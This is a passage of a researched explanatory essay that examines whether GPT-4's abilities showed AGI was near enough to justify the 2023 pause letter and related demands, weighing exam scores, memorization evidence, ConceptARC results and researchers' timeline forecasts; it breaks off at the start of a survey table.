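# Did GPT-4 show that AGI was close enough to justify emergency measures?

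## The claims and demands of spring 2023

GPT-4 is an AI model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. It could write computer code, answer exam questions and converse on nearly any subject, and within weeks its release had set off a public argument about whether companies should keep building stronger systems. Tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. One researcher called in TIME magazine for a worldwide halt with no end date. OpenAI's leaders proposed licences for their own industry, and in May the heads of three leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. These people asked for very different things, and several of them took no position on how close the danger was, so their demands do not amount to a shared claim that GPT-4 had proved human-level AI was near.

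### GPT-4 and the meaning of AGI

GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that did come next, and repeats this throughout the training text. To produce text, the finished model generates a likely next fragment, adds it to the existing text and starts again. Developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing them.

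Models like GPT-4 drew attention in 2023 because they were not programmed for one particular job. Fortune (2023), reporting on the open letter that March, gave coding, drafting legal documents and analysing data as examples of work that people had once thought only highly trained humans could do. OpenAI published GPT-4's marks in professional exams in a technical report, but did not publish the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. That omission would make "more powerful than GPT-4" difficult to use in a rule.

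Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, but more precise definitions differ. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes AGI as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) uses a looser definition, systems that "match or surpass human intelligence", without specifying whose intelligence or at which tasks. The same article reports that the philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks general intelligence presupposes sentience, the capacity to feel. If Vallor is right, no exam mark or coding test could show that a machine had general intelligence.

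Two people can agree on everything GPT-4 did and still disagree about whether AGI was near, because they may define AGI differently. A system might do most office tasks as well as an average employee many years before it beats the best specialists at almost everything, and either event could count as the arrival of AGI. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) used the word for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

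### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "immediately" and for "at least 6 months". The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, and the count on the institute's website later reached 31,810.

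The letter's central factual claim is that current AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". "Human-competitive" presumably means that a system can rival people at a task, but the letter does not define the term or specify which people or how reliably. "Becoming" is also vague, since it could describe a process that is nearly finished or one that has barely begun. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute made a stronger claim in the FAQs, writing that current systems were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks".

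The institute's staff cited two documents as evidence, both only days old. They were OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", in which Microsoft researchers who had tested an early version of the model judged it an early and incomplete form of AGI. The letter's one claim about what AI could already do therefore relied on reports from the company that built the model and from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had paid for much of it. Most outside researchers had had about a week to try GPT-4 for themselves. That doesn't make the claim false, but it is thin support for such an important claim.

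The letter continues with four questions. It asks whether people should let machines fill the news and the internet with propaganda, whether they should automate every job, whether they should create nonhuman minds that could "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The models of 2023 were enough for the first, and only the last two clearly involve something like AGI. The dozen works footnoted in support of the letter's opening sentence about "profound risks" vary just as widely. They include both "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of ordinary language models, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

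The letter did not say that AGI was imminent. It used the term only when citing a statement by OpenAI about AGI and the title of the Microsoft paper. It gave no date or probability, and the closest it came to a forecast was the word "eventually". Its argument rested on a complaint about the present, that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that nobody was planning for the consequences with the care they deserved. The claim that AGI might be near appeared in the FAQs, where the Future of Life Institute said it worked on the assumption that AGI was possible and "sooner than many expected", and added that it might be wrong. A disclaimer at the top warned that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so someone could sign the letter without sharing the institute's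 assumption.

The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not agree on one quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". The pause would cover only the largest training runs. Companies could keep selling their current products and continue other research, which the institute wanted them to redirect towards making existing systems more accurate, transparent and safe. The letter cited human cloning, changes to the human germline and gain-of-function research on pathogens as earlier cases in which society had "hit pause".

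The laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Alongside this the institute wanted companies and policymakers to speed up a long list of public measures:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of very capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
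- watermarks to help people tell synthetic material from real
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

Six months is not enough for that, as the Future of Life Institute admitted in its FAQs, where it described the pause as a way to "channel the political will". It also conceded that "more powerful than GPT-4" needed a measurable stand-in and suggested a threshold on the total computation used in a training run.

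The letter's demand does not match its principle. The principle is that nobody should build a powerful AI system without well-founded confidence that it will do good and that its dangers can be managed. Taken literally, that would require a halt for as long as it took to gain that confidence, but the demand is for a pause of "at least" six months. The phrase "at least" obscures the mismatch by allowing a longer pause, and the letter contains no test for when the pause should end.

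### A halt, a licence and a priority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, did not sign the letter. In a TIME article on 29 March 2023, he argued that it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also called for shutting down the large computing clusters and setting a limit on training computation that would fall over time. He wanted states to track sales of the specialised chips and be ready to destroy by airstrike any cluster built by a country outside the agreement. He wrote that nuclear-armed allies should even run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

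Yudkowsky made this extreme demand without giving a date for the arrival of dangerous AI. He did write as though today's children would be among the dead, which puts the danger within decades. But his main point was that nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lay, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He also thought that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. On those premises, a halt makes about as much sense for a threat fifteen years away as for one two years away, since both would come before anyone was ready.

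OpenAI's leaders wanted something much milder, at least for the time being. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could also take licences away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. A few days later, on OpenAI's website, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improved each year.

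All of this was for later systems. Below the threshold there should be no licences or audits, they wrote, and the risks of existing models were "commensurate with other Internet technologies". By that reasoning GPT-4 itself would have gone free. They also argued against any attempt to stop the development of superintelligence, which in their view would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. Yet on nearness they were more specific than anyone else in this group: they found it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains. So the clearest timeline of that spring came from people who saw no need for special restrictions on the models they were selling. (Altman's enthusiasm for regulation did not last, either. When he returned to the Senate two years later, Fortune (2025) reported, he asked for rules of a kind that "does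 not slow us down".)

The *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, was the shortest text of the season. Its single sentence declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It deliberately named no measure, no deadline and no level of AI at which the danger would begin. Its stated purpose was to make it easier to voice such worries and to show how many experts shared them. In a 2025 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the statement was meant to establish a consensus about risk, whereas the pause letter had called for a specific policy on a clear time frame.

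That made it easier for people who would never have backed a pause to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom is among the prominent signatories displayed on the pause letter. Bengio and Russell signed both the statement and the letter. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, signed the statement but is not among the letter's prominent signatories. Hinton and Bengio had both recently shortened their estimates of when AI might overtake people. IT Brew (2023) noted that the third winner of that award, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, was not among the 350 or more signatories of the statement, and the press release pointed out that no leader from Meta had signed.

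A signature on such a short statement is hard to interpret. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, saw the headlines, and two days later explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not believe AI threatened human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear war as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He also quoted and agreed with a guess by the researchers Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a major scientific advance. Nobody had polled the signatories, but the sentence they signed is consistent with that view.

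On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the resolution that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for it, and LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The audience supported the resolution by 67 to 33 percent before the debate and by 64 to 36 afterwards. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this shift as a win for the sceptics. However, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) explains that the voting system failed on the night and the organisers had to collect the second vote by email.

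### The argument in three steps

Only the pause and Yudkowsky's halt are emergency measures in the sense of exceptional restrictions, imposed quickly because of a feared danger. Licensing is closer to ordinary regulation with an unusually high threshold, and the extinction statement contains no measure at all. The reasoning that would lead from GPT-4 to an emergency measure goes like this:

1. GPT-4 had broad, human-level abilities.
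2. So AGI was near.
3. So exceptional restrictions on AI development were justified.

The institute's FAQs come closest to this argument, but their second step is an assumption that the writers admit could be mistaken. Getting from the first step to the second also requires a reason to think that the abilities GPT-4 lacked would come soon, and getting from the second to the third requires that AGI be dangerous and that a restriction would reduce the danger. The third step might also hold without the second, if propaganda or the unpredictability of new models is reason enough to stop.

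Many participants accepted one step of the argument and rejected another. OpenAI's leaders took the possibility of expert-level AI within ten years seriously enough to plan for it, but opposed special restrictions on the systems that existed then. Marcus signed the pause letter, yet Brookings counts him among the researchers who think that general intelligence will require a return to symbolic reasoning, an older approach to AI built on explicit rules. Yudkowsky, who wanted the harshest restrictions, thought the concern should be what would happen once machines became smarter than people, rather than whether they were "human-competitive".

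## Did GPT-4 have general, human-level abilities?

GPT-4 was general in the sense that one model could attempt almost any task a person could put into words, but it reached human level on only some of them. It passed the American bar exam, yet it ranked in the bottom 5 percent of competitive programmers and solved only a third of a set of simple puzzles on which ordinary people scored 91 percent. The pause letter's phrase "human-competitive" fits the bar exam result but not the other two. The Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of AGI knew that the model was uneven, but could still make their claim because they defined general intelligence loosely.

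### Microsoft's case

Sébastien Bubeck, who led the group that wrote "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", explained its reasoning that same month on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). AI researchers normally compare systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck thought these nearly useless for GPT-4, because the model had learned from so much of the internet that its training data might have included the questions. The makers of one large collection, BIG-bench, had hidden a code in it so that people could tell whether a model had trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that parts of BIG-bench got into the training data by accident. Bubeck also said that the usual benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and could not measure writing or conversation, where there is no single right answer.

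Bubeck's group made up tasks that nobody was likely to have posted online. In the best-known one, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams by typing commands. The result was crude but had a recognisable head, horn, legs and tail. *A test of artificial intelligence*, an article by Eisenstein in Nature, reports that the researchers then rewrote much of the code, deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back. GPT-4 succeeded, which required working out which shapes in the code made up the head and where a horn would go. Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening".

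The missing-horn test is better evidence than the original drawing because, even if GPT-4 had somehow memorised a TikZ unicorn, it could not have memorised the researchers' altered version. But it is a single demonstration of simple reasoning, since most seven-year-olds could say where the horn goes.

The group also gave GPT-4 mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. It passed them all, and on the Amazon interview it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck called the model "absolutely superhuman at coding", which is hard to reconcile with the scores OpenAI published. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, GPT-4's rating was below the 5th percentile. On LeetCode, where programmers practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones. Bubeck also warned that a headline saying GPT-4 was fit for a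 job at Amazon would be misleading. GPT-4 could not remember one day what had happened the day before, and interviewers don't test for this because every human candidate can.

He acknowledged other limits too, including that GPT-4 could not plan ahead. He would give it a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and ask which single digit to change so that the total changed in a particular way. A person would try out different digits before answering, but GPT-4 named one without doing so. Because the model generates each word from the text so far, it then built on its wrong guess and produced justifications for it. It also started every session with no memory of earlier ones and could not easily learn a new concept without retraining. It could not discover anything new, such as a proof of a theorem that no mathematician had proved, though later models have done so.

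Bubeck accepted his interviewer's distinction between "lowercase" general intelligence and AGI in capitals. He thought GPT-4 had the first and would reach the second if it could remember and learn. He rejected any definition that required a system to cope with every environment, since people can't do that either. GPT-4 fell far short of the Future of Life Institute's stricter standard of rivalling the best people at almost any task, and Bubeck did not claim otherwise.

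### Secret training data

The day after the paper appeared, Marcus called it a press release "masquerading as science". He thought the phrase "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI was so vague that a calculator or Siri might qualify. His more serious complaint was that neither company had disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, so nobody outside could tell whether an impressive answer came from reasoning or recall. OpenAI had also begun adding users' own experiments to its training data, he wrote, so any new test might soon end up there too. Melanie Mitchell told Eisenstein that nobody could reproduce the Microsoft experiments because it was unclear exactly which version of GPT-4 the group had used.

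There was good evidence that GPT-4's performance depended partly on recall. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor collected some of it in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, written soon after the release. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He had tested it on easy Codeforces problems, and it solved all ten from before 2021 but none of the ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones posted before 5 September and none posted after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could also produce a link to the contest the problem came from. It had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link.

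OpenAI checked for exam questions in GPT-4's training data by taking three random 50-character stretches of each question and searching for exact matches. AI Snake Oil pointed out that this method would miss a copy of the question with different names or numbers. However, OpenAI used recent problems for its own Codeforces test, so memorization did not inflate that score, which was very low.

Marcus went too far when he wrote that the paper's core claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny". Secrecy makes it impossible to be sure about any particular success on an old question, but outsiders could still write new ones, and the most useful evidence about GPT-4 came from people who did. Microsoft's group also tried to test GPT-4 on new material, using 100 LeetCode problems posted after October 2022, and it did roughly as well as the site's human users. Together with the Codeforces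 results, this suggests that GPT-4 could write ordinary code it had not seen before, and that memorization had hidden how badly it did on contest problems.

### The exam scores

The most famous result from GPT-4's release was its score on the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in most American states. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400 and put this at around the 90th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the 10th.

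The percentile was much less reliable than the score. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the researchers who ran the simulated exam had taken it from a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July, and they tend to score lower. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups. He used another Illinois chart for July candidates. No chart existed for first-time candidates, so he assumed their scores followed a bell curve and worked out its centre and spread from published averages and pass rates.

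| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. On Martínez's curve, 62 percent of first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and 31 percent score below 270, the usual pass mark. Of the 69 percent who pass, about 45 percent, or (62 − 31) / 69, score below GPT-4. (The paper's abstract gives 48.) So GPT-4 did slightly worse than the typical new lawyer overall, and much worse on the essays.

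Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, who ran the original test with two colleagues, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, when law students may have been better prepared. Neither reason resolves the objection about who takes the exam in February.

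The essay scores are also uncertain because two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked the essays themselves by comparing them with sample answers. Martínez objected that they had neither the examiners' marking guidelines nor the training that official markers get, and that they knew where the essays came from. He accepted the multiple-choice result, which he reproduced almost exactly.

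GPT-4 still passed the exam. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) put its score at 297 in the final version of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, and no state using the exam requires more than 273. They argued that its multiple-choice marks would probably have earned it a pass in at least some states even with much weaker essays. GPT-4 is unlikely to have written the essays from memory, since the questions came from July 2022, ten months after most of its training data ended.

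Passing an exam is weaker evidence of general ability for GPT-4 than for a person, though. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually do many related things that the exam doesn't cover, because human abilities tend to go together. GPT-4's abilities were more uneven. In OpenAI's results, it scored at the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, the American graduate school admissions test, but at the 54th on the writing part, where it did no better than GPT-3.5. It scored in the top 1 percent on a biology olympiad exam but between the 8th and 22nd percentiles in Advanced Placement English literature, an exam for high school students.

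AI Snake Oil adds that licensing exams rely heavily on subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. OpenAI itself wrote in the report that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

### Rewording, shortcuts and meaning

If GPT-4 understood a problem, small changes to the wording should not have mattered much. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, described two failures on altered problems. A business professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on an exam question, but when Mitchell wrote another question that tested the same concept, its answer was incoherent. GPT-4 also "failed badly" when she gave it a variant of a physical-reasoning test that Microsoft's group had offered as evidence of general intelligence.

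These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The business question was put to the older GPT-3.5, and a reader of AI Snake Oil reported that GPT-4 answered it correctly every time. Mitchell gave no details of the physical-reasoning variant, so readers can't judge how fair it was.

Better evidence came from researchers who varied problems systematically. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya's survey for Science News, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to add numbers such as 27 and 62 in base 9, a system with no digit 9, where the answer is 100 instead of 89. The model did better than chance but far worse than in ordinary arithmetic. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues asked GPT-4 and two older models to multiply numbers of different lengths. The models were perfect on one- and two-digit numbers and almost always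 wrong on four- and five-digit ones. Sometimes the final answer was right although the steps were wrong, which suggests that the model had remembered the answer. Most people would also make mistakes in base 9, so that result alone is weak evidence that GPT-4 fell short of human ability. The multiplication result is stronger evidence, since anyone who has learned the method can apply it to longer numbers.

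Mitchell also worried that a machine can pass a test by using a shortcut that the test's designers never noticed. One system for spotting skin cancer had learned to look for a ruler in the photograph, because doctors tended to put one beside malignant tumours. GPT-4 may have used similar shortcuts on tests of "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In one test, a character named Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. GPT-4 solved nearly all of 40 such problems, and Bubeck said he could not tell it from an adult in this respect. But other researchers ran controlled variations of the tests and concluded that GPT-4 and similar models were relying on "shallow heuristics".

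The linguist Emily Bender raises a more basic objection. Language has both form, the words and their patterns, and meaning, which connects the words to the things people use them to talk about. Bender argues that a model trained on text can learn only from the form, so its fluency is no evidence that it understands anything. She co-wrote the 2021 paper that gave language models the name "stochastic parrots", because, as Eisenstein summarises it, they stitch together plausible language by probability without understanding it.

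Not everyone who studies these models agrees. Samuel Bowman of New York University told Eisenstein that there were "glimmers of evidence" that the models represent objects and people in ways well removed from the words. A model that reads a story, for instance, can map the space where it takes place. GPT-4's drawing of the unicorn's horn also supports this view.

Bender's argument matters a great deal to whether GPT-4 was intelligent, but much less to the case for a pause. A program that can do an office job or write convincing propaganda will have the same effect on the world whether or not it understands what it is doing. Her more practical point, which AI Snake Oil takes up, is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine, a concern that applies to every exam in OpenAI's report.

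### ConceptARC

Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute had a test that met many of these objections, because it used new puzzles, required almost no knowledge, and tested each idea in several ways. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) describes the test, which is based on ARC, an earlier set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, "before" and "after", that all follow the same hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

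In one ConceptARC puzzle, each "before" grid contains several coloured shapes, one above another. The "after" grid is made by removing the top and bottom shapes, whatever their size, colour or number. Most people see this rule quickly.

The researchers chose 16 such concepts, including "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten puzzles for each. Every puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 test grids in all. The puzzles for each concept vary enough that a solver that had only learned a trick for one should fail on the next. For example, in one puzzle about sameness the solver must keep only the objects that have the same shape, and in another only the lines that run in the same direction.

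People solved 91 percent of the puzzles, with three guesses at each. That figure excludes 67 of the 482 participants, who had failed very easy puzzles or given empty or nonsensical explanations, so it describes people who were trying. GPT-4 received the grids as rows of numbers, each standing for a colour, and at first solved at most 25 percent. The instructions had been minimal, so Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, retested it with fuller instructions and a solved example. GPT-4 then solved 33 percent, again with three guesses.

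GPT-4 did much worse when it was given the puzzles as pictures, as people had been, instead of as numbers. In case the numbers had put it at an unfair disadvantage, the researchers tested a version of GPT-4 that could take in images on the 48 easiest puzzles. It solved about a quarter of them, while GPT-4 working from text solved 69 percent and people solved 95 percent.

This is the clearest evidence that GPT-4 fell short of people at something basic. But a high score would not have proved general intelligence, because a program that only searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations solved 52 percent of the problems.

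Two years later, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mitchell's group, tested "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o3 solved 77 percent of the puzzles from text, against 73 percent for people. The human figure comes from the same 2023 experiment as the earlier 91 percent, but is lower because the new study counted only the first guess. GPT-4's 33 percent is not directly comparable with o3's score either, because GPT-4 had three tries, so the real improvement was probably larger than the 44-point difference.

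The models still did badly on images. The best result was 29 percent, by o3 when it could write and run code to analyse the picture. Without code, it scored 6 percent.

Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state the rule it had used. For the puzzle about removing the top and bottom shapes, the rule from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and delete the first two. That rule fits the examples but doesn't depend on the shapes' positions, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. When o3 was given the puzzles as text, about 27 percent of its correct answers were based on rules that were wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 percent for people.

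The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the rules people gave, and people working from pictures never saw the colour numbers that misled Gemini. When given the puzzles as images, o3 had the opposite problem, stating the intended rule for 40 percent of them but producing the right grid for only 29 percent.

The 2023 result still describes GPT-4 accurately, but it is no longer a reason to think that language models in general cannot solve such puzzles, at least when they get them as text. Mitchell's group now objects to how the models reach their answers. That objection is harder to settle, and it sets a stricter standard than the group used in 2023, when Moskvichev and colleagues wrote that a solver that got most of the puzzles for a concept right would probably have "a rich understanding of the concept". On text, o3 met the 2023 standard or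 came close, but when the researchers examined its rules, they found that about a quarter of its correct answers did not rest on the concept at all.

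## Did GPT-4's abilities mean that AGI was near?

GPT-4's abilities did not by themselves show that AGI was near. They showed how far language models had come by March 2023, but a forecast also needs a rate of progress and some idea of how far there is to go. Nobody could measure either well at the time. Still, the researchers who shortened their AGI timelines that year were right to expect fast progress. By early 2025 the best model could complete tasks about ten times as long as GPT-4 could. Much of that improvement came from methods developers added after GPT-4.

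### Level and rate

*'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* (Taylor, 2023), a Fortune article, reports a May 2023 BBC interview in which Hinton said that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, "as far as I can tell". He said that GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than any person but was worse at reasoning. But he was worried about the "rate of progress".

People have misjudged that rate before. Mitchell recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. She argued in 2023 that flawed tests made it hard to conclude that AI matched human intelligence or soon would. She was right about GPT-4's level, but the same flaws meant that the tests could not show that AGI was far away either.

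The AI company Anthropic made the most explicit calculation in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before GPT-4's release. The calculation starts from "scaling laws", the finding that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation. GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2, which accounted for most of the improvement. Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 had used about 50 times as much as GPT-3, and expected a further 1,000-fold increase within five years. Many of its staff felt that an increase of that size could bring human-level performance on most tasks.

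That last step is the weak one, because scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next word, and no law converts that into the ability to run a laboratory or manage a building site. Anthropic admitted that the step relied on intuition, and concluded only that there was a more than 10 percent chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years. That chance is high enough to plan for, but much too low to show that AGI was probably near.

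### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton first shortened his AI forecast before GPT-4's launch. In CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI* (2023), published on 25 March, he said that he had until recently expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take "20 years or less". CBS had recorded the interview on 1 March, according to the video description that the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted. In a fuller transcript, *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, he also would not completely rule out five years.

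At the start of May, Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without worrying about the company's business. Later that month he spoke to NPR. Allyn (2023), *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, gives his old estimate as 30 to 50 years and his new one as "maybe only five". That year TIME put his estimate at 5 to 20 years. He was describing slightly different milestones to different interviewers, and even his account of what he used to think changed between March and May, so these estimates shouldn't be read as careful measurements of a shrinking gap.

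Hinton was unsettled partly by a Google chatbot that seemed to understand a joke he told it. More generally, he thought digital networks might learn better than brains, which can't copy what they know into one another. A company can run many identical copies of a network on different material and combine the resulting changes, so that every copy benefits. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Fortune (2023) reported that by May he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

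Digital networks don't learn better in every way, though. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a Senate subcommittee that it would take tens of thousands of human lifetimes to read what ChatGPT had absorbed. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that, so the brain still seems to learn more from each word. Sharing is an advantage, but it mostly affects how far machines could surpass people once they can learn the same things, and we can't infer from it when that will be.

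GPT-4 mattered more to Bengio. He told WNYC Studios that most researchers had expected systems as competent as ChatGPT and GPT-4 in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level intelligence in perhaps 50. In his Senate testimony of 25 July 2023, he put his own earlier estimate between "a few decades and a century" and his new one between a few years and a couple of decades. In an essay that August, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he estimated 5 to 20 years "with 90% confidence".

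Bengio writes in the essay that when ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found them, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more. Then GPT-4 made visible progress on deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had changed nothing fundamental and had just used more computation and more or better data. If so, AI was overcoming one of the supposed obstacles to AGI without a new idea. He had also been working for over two years on a method that he thought might close the rest of the gap.

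This is a better argument than any single exam score, since it compares two models and addresses what made the difference between them. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design secret, so Bengio could only say it was "likely" that nothing fundamental had changed. He also told the senators that he and LeCun believed AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning, whereas Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably known already.

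### The laboratories and LeCun

The heads of the laboratories were at least as optimistic about the speed of progress. In May 2023 Hassabis said that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", because he saw no reason for progress to slow (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that August that in two or three years a model might pass for a "generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation. He said it might still be unable to take over AI research or change the economy much. Both men had a commercial interest in such predictions, but not everyone in the industry made them. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere whom Hinton had mentored, told CBS he didn't think current technology led naturally to AGI.

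LeCun had made that objection in a tweet of 4 February 2023, calling LLMs an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level AI. If he was right, GPT-4 could be a huge improvement on GPT-3 and still bring AGI no closer. The disagreement was more about how to reach human-level AI than about when it would arrive. In his testimony, Bengio listed LeCun among those who now expected it within a few years to a couple of decades.

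LeCun gave his reasons in several talks. At MIT in July 2023, LeCun (2023) said that people and animals learn new tasks quickly and understand how the world works, while machines need enormous numbers of examples or trials. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he listed persistent memory among the requirements for intelligence. In slides for a Harvard talk that month, LeCun (2024) added that a language model performs a fixed number of computational steps to produce each word fragment, however hard the question is. He concluded that such models "do not really reason" or plan, and listed mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among their weaknesses.

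The point about computation is correct for a single word fragment, but a model that writes out a thousand intermediate steps before answering produces many more fragments, so it does far more computation than if it answered at once. It can also build on each step. The "reasoning" models that appeared in late 2024 work this way, and mathematics has since become one of the things language models do best.

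LeCun's points about the physical world and about learning from few examples have held up better. Brown University (2026) reports that in April 2026 he still saw the language-model approach as essentially a dead end. He wants systems that learn from video, audio and other data to predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to plan.

### Surveys and forecasters

A few famous researchers changing their minds is weak evidence about what the field thought. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed many more researchers before and after GPT-4. In the summer of 2022 it polled 738 who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023 it polled 2,778 from six conferences and journals. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results of the second survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

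In both surveys, respondents answered two similar-sounding questions: when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. Respondents were to assume that science continued without major disruption, and to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

| Who gave the forecast | Milestone | 50 percent chance by |
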